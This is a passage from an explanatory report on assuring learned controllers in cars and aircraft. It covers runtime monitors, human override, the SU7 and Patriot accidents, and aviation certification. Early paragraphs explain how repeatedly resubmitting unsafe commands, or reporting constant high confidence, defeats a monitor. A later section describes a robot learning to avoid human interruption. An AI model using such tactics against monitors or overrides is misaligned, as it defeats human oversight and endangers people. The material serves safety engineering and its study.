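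The result breaks down if the monitor tests commands one at a time and lets the controller try again. Suppose each test wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time. If a learned planner submits unsafe routes until the monitor accepts one, and the errors are independent, the chance of an unsafe route after k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

or 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. The planner does not have to be malicious, since many planners generate several candidates as a matter of course. A rule that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence is just as harmful, because a retrained controller may report high confidence all the time.

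A deeper problem arises when two situations look the same to the sensors but call for different actions. Suppose a camera produces almost identical images of an empty road at dusk and of the same road with a pedestrian in a dark coat. Driving on is safe only on the empty road. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the monitor lets the car drive on when the pedestrian is there, and β is the chance that it stops the car on the empty road. δ measures how well the sensor data separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the monitor stops the car on only 1% of empty roads, it lets the car drive on when the pedestrian is there at least 99% of the time if δ is 0, and at least 9% of the time if δ is 0.9.

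This limit applies to every monitor, however good its logic. Engineers can rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by fencing off the road. They can instead allow only commands that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the distance the sensors can reliably see, or hand over to the backup controller whenever the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

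Under the theorem, engineers can therefore change some learned components freely but not others. Wan and colleagues require the estimate of the machine's state, the check and the backup to stay the same. An F-16 that gets its position from conventional instruments could meet that condition even if its engineers replaced the learned pilot every week. In a car whose monitor relies on a learned pedestrian detector, engineers could replace the planner, but retraining the detector would change the state estimate, and they would have to re-examine the safety argument.

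Shared sensors are another weak point. A monitor that read the same faulty vane as MCAS would also have calculated that the nose was too high. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends pairing different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

A monitor also covers only the hazards its designers anticipated. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or run out of time. A Simplex monitor built to prevent crashes detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the car completed 73%. A retrained controller could pass every collision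 check and still drive into a street that the police have closed.

### Machines that cannot stop and monitors that switch too often

A backup controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to. A car can often brake to a halt, though this isn't safe everywhere, for instance on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. A small drone can land. A fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving, so its backup may circle in clear air, but only until the fuel runs out. A spacecraft's backup may enter an orbit that stays away from other craft.

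The right backup action can also depend on facts that the monitor lacks. The Cruise taxi followed a simple, fixed rule to pull over while a woman was underneath it. Such a rule would be easy to verify against its specification, but the specification was wrong for that situation.

Needless switching can itself be dangerous, since each false alarm makes the car brake for no reason. A poorly retrained controller that keeps proposing unsafe commands would trigger the backup more often, so engineers should limit how often the backup takes over, even if they have shown that each takeover is safe for the car. They can reduce rapid switching between the two controllers by keeping the backup in control until some condition holds, such as a clear path ahead, instead of returning control as soon as the danger passes.

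The designers of the F-16 system gave avoiding false alarms priority over preventing collisions. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the pilots' choices that the system should not act until the aircraft is less than 1.5 seconds from the point where a recovery would scrape the ground. The system also does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which prevents a faulty sensor from causing it to steer the aircraft into the ground but leaves the pilot without protection. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said during its development that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so.

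## Operator override and its limits

In an operator override, a person stops, corrects or replaces the controller's action while the machine is running. The F-16's collision-avoidance system does the reverse, taking over from a pilot who has failed. People can notice hazards that no designer anticipated, such as a woman trapped under a taxi. But they react more slowly than a runtime monitor, and they have little reason to keep watching a machine that seldom fails.

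### Four forms of override

| Form | The person must see | The person must decide | The person must do | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A danger near the machine | Whether to stop | Press a button | A second or two |
| Taking over control | The danger and everything around it | What the machine should do instead | Steer, brake or fly | Seconds in a car, sometimes minutes in an aircraft |
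| Veto | The planned action and the evidence for it | Whether the action is justified | Approve or cancel | Seconds to about a minute in air defence |
| Remote assistance | Video and data from a distant machine | The answer to the machine's query | Send the answer | Seconds to minutes, while the machine waits |

An emergency stop is the simplest override decision, but it can still come too late. If a robot arm moves at one metre per second towards a worker half a metre away, a colleague has half a second to press the button, which is too little time for almost anyone. Factories therefore fence robots off, and limit them to a quarter of a metre per second when a technician guides them by hand from inside the fence. At that speed, the arm takes two seconds to travel half a metre.

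Under a consent rule, a machine acts only if a person approves, whereas under a veto rule it acts unless a person cancels the action. The Patriot air-defence system has a mode for each, as John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. If the operator is distracted or undecided, the system therefore does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

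Remote assistance suits machines that can wait for a reply. Waymo's remote staff answer queries that the car's software sends when it has low confidence in how to proceed, and the software continues to drive. Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies because connecting takes time. Cruise's staff took up to five seconds to connect to the taxi in San Francisco, and a car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time.

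Staffing is another limit. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help per hour (invented figures). The company needs about 17 operators on average, but 500 if half the cars request help in the same minute. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation, and that a surge in these requests delayed the answers.

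### The time budget

An override prevents harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time to harm

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v with deceleration b, the stopping distance used for runtime monitors, v·t + v²/(2b), must be less than the distance d to the obstacle. Here t is the driver's total for the first three steps. Dividing by v gives

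t + v/(2b) < d/v

The right-hand side is the time to harm if the car kept its speed.

Researchers have measured takeover time mostly in driving simulators. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

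The time budget for a takeover also has to be long enough for drivers who respond more slowly than average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over at motorway speed when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest takeover took 25.7 seconds. People would presumably respond faster in an emergency, but these times measure only how soon a driver takes control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

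This table applies the formula to a car travelling at 116 km/h, or 32.2 metres per second, with hard braking of 8 m/s²:

| Driver | Time before braking (s) | Distance needed (m) | Warning needed (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very quick | 1.0 | 97 | 3.0 |
| Average across the 129 studies | 2.7 | 152 | 4.7 |
| Median after reading, no emergency | 6.1 | 261 | 8.1 |
| Slowest of the 26, no emergency | 25.7 | 893 | 27.7 |

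### The Xiaomi SU7 crash, 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, China, killing all three people on board, whom Shen identifies as university students. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, an assistance system that manages speed and lane changes while the driver supervises. Roadworks had closed the original lane and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway.

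The published timeline comes from Xiaomi, which drew it from vehicle data that it also gave to the police, according to Gizmochina (2025). KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* notes that the company released only part of the data.

| Time | Event according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assisted driving begins, with the car at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The system detects an obstacle, gives a warning and starts to slow the car |
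| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and brakes at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right and brakes at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

Global Times reports that the warning came two to four seconds before the collision, which gives the range in the last row. If the average speed in those seconds was halfway between 116 and 97 km/h, the barrier was about 60 to 120 metres away when the warning sounded. The driver took over within about a second, much faster than the average in experiments. With full braking from that moment, the car would have needed 97 metres to stop, so the driver could have stopped in time only if the distance was near the upper end of the range. A driver with the average takeover time would have hit the barrier at any distance in the range.

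The driver did not brake fully. The car slowed by only 19 km/h, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 m/s². A driver with one second to understand a closed lane at night may reasonably try to steer around the barrier first, and a fast takeover does not guarantee the right manoeuvre.

The log is some evidence that the driver had not been supervising properly. Fortune (2025) reports earlier alerts, apparently because the driver was not holding the wheel. But the published data do not show when an attentive driver could first have seen the barrier, or why the system recognised it so late. This version of the car relied on cameras and had no lidar, a laser distance sensor fitted to more expensive versions. That may explain the late warning, though nobody has shown that it does. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that the crash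 prompted Chinese regulators to draw up stricter rules for driver assistance.

### The Patriot shootings, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had more time than the SU7's driver, and they still shot down two friendly aircraft.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March 2003. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The classification rules were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq was known to have.

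The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They could check the classification with Identification Friend or Foe, in which a radar station sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery used the encrypted version, but the Tornado's equipment did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed without a warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use the unencrypted version because the codes for it had not been loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

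The crew, who had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

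A minute was enough time to cancel the launch, but the crew lacked independent information. Nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check, and both versions of the only outside check had failed.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April a Patriot nevertheless shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Accounts differ. Hawley writes that radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

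According to Central Command's account, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), also states that the system misclassified the aircraft, which fits Central Command's account better than it fits his later one. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. A superior may have rejected the board's recommendation.

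If Hawley is right about the order, standby was dangerous because the command to prepare had the effect of a command to fire. On Central Command's account, the operators treated agreement between two Patriot batteries as independent confirmation, although the batteries used the same kind of radar and software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and criticised the largely automatic operating method, which suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, so the two shootings amount to one mistake in about 20,000 friendly flights. However, US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, nine against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. An operator who sees an alarm needs the 18% figure, because it describes how often the alarm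 is wrong.

### What the Patriot crews were expected to do

Hawley blames the shootings less on the crews than on decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated the functions they could and left the rest to people without checking whether they could handle it. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army drilled crews in routines and moved them to other jobs before they became experts. In his view, a system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require human control.

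Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper. After the shootings, the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that training alone can do this.

The Army made several changes. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent for each engagement. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for headquarters and better classification software. These changes address the missing information and the confusing standby procedure. Training improved less. Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses had not become much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

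### Attention while supervising reliable automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to supervise the automation and handle the cases the designers couldn't automate. Even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Manual skills fade without practice, yet the operator has to take over when something is wrong and the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators have the fewest chances to practise.

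In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked 24 people to carry out two manual flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed only about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about four fifths. In a second experiment, people with no other task noticed nearly all of the failures. The problem therefore seems to arise when supervisors have something else to do, and most people in cars and control rooms eventually will.

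Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. At the end of the drive, the automated car did not react to a stationary car or a bag in its lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. They lost time in the second term of the budget, time to understand, which an eye-tracking camera does not measure.

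### What learning changes

Supervisors had these problems long before learned controllers, and the Patriot's software was hand-written. Learning makes some of them worse.

An operator can learn the stated limits of hand-written automation, for example that lane keeping switches off below a certain speed. A learned controller comes with no stated limits, so the operator can't tell when to pay more attention. Human vision partly compensates, because people do not make all the mistakes a neural network makes. However, dusk and glare affect both, so their errors are not independent.

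Good average performance also makes supervisors less vigilant, which can cancel much of an improvement in the controller. In an invented example, a controller makes 10 dangerous mistakes per 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so one gets through. Engineers then retrain the controller until it makes only one mistake per 1,000 hours, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 30%. Now 0.7 mistakes per 1,000 hours get through, a reduction of only 30% even though the controller makes 90% fewer mistakes.

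Control often passes to the operator in the hardest situations. A detector of unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm in conditions that are rare in the training data, such as a diverted motorway at night, and drivers have little experience of them either. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator notices the fault only when the controller reaches its limit.

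Overrides during training can change what the controller learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person switches it off and carries it inside. Going out then earns less reward, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even in dry weather. The outcome depends on the learning rule. After each step, the Sarsa algorithm estimates the value of an action as r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward, s′ the next state, a′ the next action actually taken, Q the estimated value of that action and γ a discount for later rewards. If a person forces a′, that affects the estimate. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) with max Q(s′, a), the value of the best next action available, whatever the person made the robot do. Orseau and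 Armstrong prove that, with enough exploration, Q-learning still converges on the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, and they show how to modify Sarsa to do the same. A frozen model cannot learn from an override in service, but retraining it on logs that contain interventions can bring the effect back.

### Comparing the remedies

Driver monitoring uses a camera or a sensor in the steering wheel to detect inattention. The Volvo experiment shows that reminders can keep drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but that more than a quarter may crash anyway. The SU7 had issued alerts about the driver's hands before it crashed, and Teslas continued to crash after a recall that strengthened their warnings. Monitoring is worth having because a driver who is asleep or reading has almost no chance of intervening in time, but a safety argument cannot rely on it alone.

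An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds reacted faster but generally made worse decisions. However, a system can warn only of problems it detects. If the network misses a barrier, the driver has to notice both the barrier and the lack of a warning.

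A machine that stops safely without human help avoids the driver's reaction time altogether. If the SU7 had braked at 8 m/s² from the moment of its warning, it would have needed 65 metres. At the shortest distance compatible with the timeline, 60 metres, it would have hit the barrier at

√(32.2² − 2 × 8 × 60) ≈ 9 metres per second

or about 32 km/h instead of 97, and from 65 metres or more it would have stopped. This leaves out the moment the brakes take to build up pressure. The F-16's recovery over Arizona is the best real example, because no warning could have helped its unconscious pilot. The method still depends on detecting the danger and on having a safe place to stop, and the San Francisco power cut showed how many stopped cars can block a city.

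Restricting the operating conditions helps even if neither the driver nor the detector improves. With the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds and the same braking, a driver can stop within 60 metres from about 58 km/h and within 120 metres from about 98 km/h. A speed limit for assisted driving near roadworks would therefore have given an ordinary driver a chance to stop that they did not have at 116 km/h. Such restrictions also make a system less useful. After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force allowed batteries to fire only with its specific permission, and they shot down no more friendly aircraft during the campaign. But Hawley notes that permission often takes longer to obtain than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence.

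Automatic stopping and narrower operating conditions are easier to justify than monitoring and warnings, because they change the parts of the budget that engineers can calculate. Monitoring and warnings rely on the parts that vary most from person to person.

### Protection or blame

Supporters of operator override consider it indispensable because every other safeguard covers only what its designers foresaw. The crew that landed a 737 MAX safely the evening before the Lion Air crash did so without help from the designers of MCAS. The Defense Science Board drew the same conclusion from the Patriot shootings and called for more operator control. Even Hawley accepts highly automated fire only in situations such as a mass missile attack, where people would be too slow.

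Critics reply that an override often protects the manufacturer more than the public. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the force. After the Tempe crash, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that brittleness and opacity in weapons are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

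The critics are right about responsibility, but their argument is a reason to measure how often override works rather than remove it. Manufacturers can test ordinary operators with realistic failures and no warning, then enter the share of failures they miss in the fault tree. If drivers miss 28% of failures, as in the Volvo experiment, supervision prevents 72% of the accidents those failures would otherwise cause. A manufacturer that assumes drivers miss none leaves the remaining 28% out of its analysis.

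## Approval of learned components in aviation

Before an aircraft enters service, aviation authorities decide how far its maker may rely on pilots to catch failures and how much evidence the maker must supply about the software. For hand-written software, they use an established method that traces code to requirements. Engineers cannot trace the weights of a neural network to requirements in this way, and authorities in Europe and the US have not yet finished a replacement method.

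### DO-178C for hand-written software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its EU counterpart, EASA, both accept DO-178C, a guideline for airborne software. The worst effect of a failure determines the software's integrity level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

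| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Checked independently | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition changes the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Each decision goes both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Each statement runs |
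| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The developer turns the system requirements into high-level software requirements, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Each requirement and each piece of code must trace to the level above, and reviewers check the links in both directions. Some requirements don't come from a higher-level one, such as a rule that the software must reject a sensor reading older than a tenth of a second. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and the developer must send them to the safety engineers, who check whether they create a new hazard.

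Testers write their tests from the requirements and only then measure structural coverage, partly to find behaviour that no requirement specifies. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

### Full coverage of a small network

Suppose a network steers an aircraft back to the centreline of the runway after landing. Its input x is the aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline, from −10 to 10 metres, and its output y is a steering command, where positive means right. The correct command is y = −x. Training has produced this network with three neurons (an invented example):

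y = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) + 10 · max(0, x − 8)

The program runs one short loop for each neuron. It multiplies x by a weight, adds a constant, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, multiplies that by another weight, and adds it to the total. The only decision in the code is whether the result is negative.

A single test at x = 5 runs every line. The result is negative for the first neuron and positive for the second, so the decision takes both branches. Since the decision has only one condition, the test also meets the coverage requirement for level A. The network's output of −5 is correct, but the test misses the fault in the third neuron because that neuron contributes nothing to this output.

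| Position x (m) | Correct command | Network's command |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 |
| 8.1 | −8.1 | −7.1 |
| 9 | −9 | 1 |
| 10 | −10 | 10 |

Beyond about 8.9 metres to the right, the network steers the aircraft further right and off the runway.

Researchers have proposed a stricter measure, neuron coverage, which requires the tests to activate every neuron at least once. Tests at −5 and 8.1 metres meet this requirement and also switch each neuron off at least once. The command at 8.1 metres is slightly weak but in the right direction, so a tester might accept it and miss the fault.

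Traceability has the same gap. The loop can be fully traced to the requirement "calculate the network's output", but the weight of 10 can't be traced to any requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) identifies this as the obstacle to the usual bottom-up approval. An engineer could still find the fault in this network by plotting y against x, but couldn't make such a plot if the input were a camera image.

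### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, which adds controlled processes for data, training and model checks. Engineers usually draw the traditional process as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests up the other. In a joint report with the Swiss company Daedalean, EASA turned the V into a W by adding a second V for data and training.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The network can illustrate the steps, although they did not apply the W to it.

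1. **Operational domain.** Engineers state the conditions in which the whole system will work, and more detailed ones for the learned part. For the runway network these would include the light, the weather, the kinds of runway and the position of the camera. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, explains that this description stands in for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check whether the input lay within the declared conditions.

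2. **Data requirements.** Engineers specify which conditions the data must cover and how accurate the labels must be, then check the collected data against this. They keep the final test data separate from the training data. The runway network learned from 179,327 simulator images taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. All of them show one runway from a camera on the right wing, so they could not support approval for other runways or camera positions.

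3. **Training and model checks.** Engineers record how they trained the model and test it on images it has not seen. They also check that small disturbances do not change its answers much. A network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. Training on all four conditions cut the night score to 15.7, still four to six times as high as the scores by day. A developer would have to improve this result or exclude night landings.

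4. **Implementation checks.** The aircraft's computer may store the weights with fewer digits or prepare the images differently, so engineers repeat the tests on the final hardware and software. The runway network receives pictures of only 8 by 16 pixels, each the average of the 16 brightest pixels in a block of 256. If the onboard software averaged the whole block, the network would receive different pictures from those it trained on, although its weights would be correct.

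5. **Final verification.** Engineers independently check the records of the data and training steps, then test the complete component against the requirements they started from.

A data requirement would probably have exposed the fault in the three-neuron network. If the test set had to include every whole metre from −10 to 10, the tests at 9 and 10 would have failed. The W replaces coverage of the code with coverage of the operating conditions. This suits a learned component better, but engineers can list the positions on a runway far more easily than everything that might appear in a picture of one.

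The process also needs numerical limits, and the size of the test set restricts what the developer can claim. The runway network's test set has 26,396 images. By the 3/p rule, even if the network made no errors on the test set, the developer could claim only an error rate below about one in 8,800 images. In practice the claim would have to be weaker, because images taken a second apart during the same landing are not independent.

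### The European proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA has published non-binding concept papers on machine learning. The first, in 2021, covered only systems that assist people (Aviation Today, 2021). A second edition in March 2024 added systems that act under human supervision.

The first step towards binding rules was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. EASA planned to follow it in 2026 with a second proposal, which would add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.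 Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes specialists at CAE, a training company, who describe the requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. Manufacturers will therefore still need a detailed standard that explains how to meet them.

EASA assigns AI systems a level based on how much they leave to people. These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could do.

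| AI level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1 | Presents information or suggests an action | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out actions | Can override it at any time |
| 3A | Acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Acts with full authority | Takes no part |

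NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA took comments on it until 12 August and calls it a "vector of exploration" (EASA, 2026).

Reinforcement learning changes the data step of the W-shaped process because it has no fixed set of labelled examples for engineers to inspect. They would instead have to justify the simulator, its scenarios and the reward function.

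mefby describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, so the person cannot help with a failure that the system does not detect. Under delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful human, much as a runtime monitor does. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. That article calls for oversight by natural persons, so counting a machine as the overseer is a generous reading of it.

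According to the same post, EASA also proposes a credit for systems with a net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system does when it fails and ignored the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system shown to make flying safer could drop one assurance level. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a fixed minimum level, and an EASA board would have to agree to it.

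Counting a system's safety benefit when setting its assurance level is attractive. For example, an assessment of the F-16's collision-avoidance system that considered only false alarms would leave out the pilots it has saved. But a lower level means less evidence. For hand-written software, going from level B to level C removes seven objectives and 13 independent checks. The developer would also have to prove the benefit, which requires extensive operation if the accidents the system is meant to prevent are rare.

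EASA would allow such data to be collected in shadow operations, in which the system runs without controlling anything. These work well for a traffic detector, because its detections can be compared with the aircraft that were actually present. They provide weaker evidence for a learned controller, because the pilot's commands, not the controller's, determine what the sensors measure next.

### ED-324 and flight controls

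The detailed standard that manufacturers need is still in preparation. SAE International, an engineering association, and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The document, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, treats the model and the data processing around it as one unit, so that existing standards can still govern the rest of the aircraft.

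The seventh draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning. It leaves out information security and human factors, and it does not allow any use above level C, a limit the committee presents as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

This rules out the most important uses in flight controls. A failure that could pitch the aircraft into the ground is catastrophic, so the function needs level A, and a manufacturer could not use the standard for a learned controller with full authority over the elevators. The manufacturer could use the standard for a system that proposes a flight path and leaves the decision to the pilot, provided that a wrong proposal would have no worse than a major effect. Aviation's system guidelines also let engineers give one part a lower level if an independent part can contain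 its failures, so a runtime monitor might bring a learned controller within the limit.

The limit works only if engineers classify the hazard correctly. Boeing classified unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS in normal flight as major. A learned function whose worst hazard was classified as major would fall under level C and so within the draft's scope, however dangerous it proved in service.

Engineers could formally meet the restriction to supervised learning by training a controller with reinforcement learning and then training a second network, by supervised learning, to copy its commands. The first network's commands would then be the labels, and the developer would still have to show that they are correct. ACAS Xu is a better case because its networks copy a decision table that engineers can check.

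The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and a second ballot was due in March 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027, so a standard for controllers trained that way is further off.

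### The American approach

The FAA deals with new technology case by case. When a manufacturer applies for approval of something that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed way to show that the product is safe. This lets the FAA tailor the evidence it requires to each product, but issue papers are usually confidential, so other manufacturers and the public learn little from them.

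The American and European approaches differ less in practice than they appear to. Until its rules are finished, EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions. Daedalean says that in April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper, and EASA its equivalent, for the company's system for detecting other aircraft.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls for an incremental approach that starts with low-risk uses and keeps existing standards where they fit. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential in autonomous flight control, but also uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

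One candidate for a new method is the Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative that began in 2016. A developer would have to show that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

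The Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) don't refer to code, so they can apply to a neural network as well as to a conventional program. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that they are too abstract to serve as a complete method of approval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) suggests combining them with a W-shaped process and a switch to a backup controller. The most detailed attempt to apply them is a runway study by Paul and colleagues, most of whom work at GE. The FAA published it in July 2026 but states that it is not FAA policy.

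### A worked argument for runway alignment

The study's hypothetical system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each feeding its own neural network. An input filter in front of each network blocks images unlike the training data. The flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. Steering off the runway could be catastrophic, so the system needs level A assurance. Paul and colleagues would use the Overarching Properties to approve the networks and could keep DO-178C for the ordinary software around them.

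To establish intent, the developer must show that the requirements capture what the aircraft's operator needs and that the training data suit the foreseeable conditions. The data are included because they determine the network's detailed behaviour, as low-level requirements determine a program's. They must therefore cover every known variation, apart from deliberate attacks, that can affect the network's output.

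The argument for correctness depends on tests with a separate set of data. The developers who train the network must not use the test data, and the testers must not use the training data. Otherwise the developers could tune the network to the tests. The testers check the trained model first and then the version on the aircraft's computer.

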